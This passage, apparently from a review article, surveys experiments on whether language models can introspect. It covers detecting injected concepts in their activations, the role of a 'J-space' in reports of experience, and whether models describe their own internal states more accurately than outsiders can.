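If information is available for report, a model should be able to say that it is there. Lindsey tested this in 2025 by adding the pattern for a concept to a model's activity and asking whether the model noticed an injected thought. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials, and it hardly ever claimed to notice anything when he had added nothing. It sometimes reported an injection before writing anything related to the concept, so in those trials it could not have inferred the injection from its own words.

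Gurnee and colleagues used a variant in which they began the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, so the model only had to name it. When they injected nothing, the model's most likely answer was "elephant", which had also appeared in the lens readings while the model was processing the question. When they injected a pattern such as the one for "lightning", the model named the injected concept in most trials. Injecting the part of a concept outside the J-space rarely worked, even at several times the strength. Switching off the components that copy J-space patterns between positions cut the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while switching off other randomly chosen components did not reduce it.

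These results show that a model's answer can depend on its internal state, but naming a thought is easier when the researchers have already supplied the claim that there is one. In 2026, by contrast, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald found that open models could often detect that something unusual had happened to their activity without being able to identify the injected concept. The models tended to guess common words such as "apple".

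Reports about experience are harder to check. When asked to narrate its stream of consciousness, Sonnet 4.5 normally uses words for sensation and feeling. When researchers suppressed part of the J-space, its account stayed fluent but became flat and mechanical, while other disturbances of the same size had little effect. Suppressing the J-space also flattened the model's description of someone opening a letter from a long-lost acquaintance. The J-space therefore seems to support writing about anyone's experience, so the model's dependence on it does not show that its descriptions of itself are true.

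A better sign of self-knowledge would be a model that describes itself more accurately than an outsider could. The evidence is mixed. Felix Binder and colleagues reported in 2024 that models could learn to predict their own answers to simple questions better than other models trained on the same behaviour could, but this advantage did not extend to more complex tasks. In 2025, Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald tested 21 open models on their judgements of grammar and found that a model's stated judgements predicted its own internal probabilities no better than they predicted those of a very similar model.

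Plunkett, one of the invited commentators, had obtained a more positive result in 2025. He and his colleagues trained two OpenAI models to make choices, such as which flat to buy, by giving particular weights to features like size and location. The training examples showed the choices but not the weights. When the researchers asked how much each feature mattered, the models gave answers that broadly matched the weights, and further training made these answers more accurate. The weights had been generated at random, so the models could not have been repeating a standard explanation, as Claude 3.5 Haiku apparently did when it described carrying the 1.
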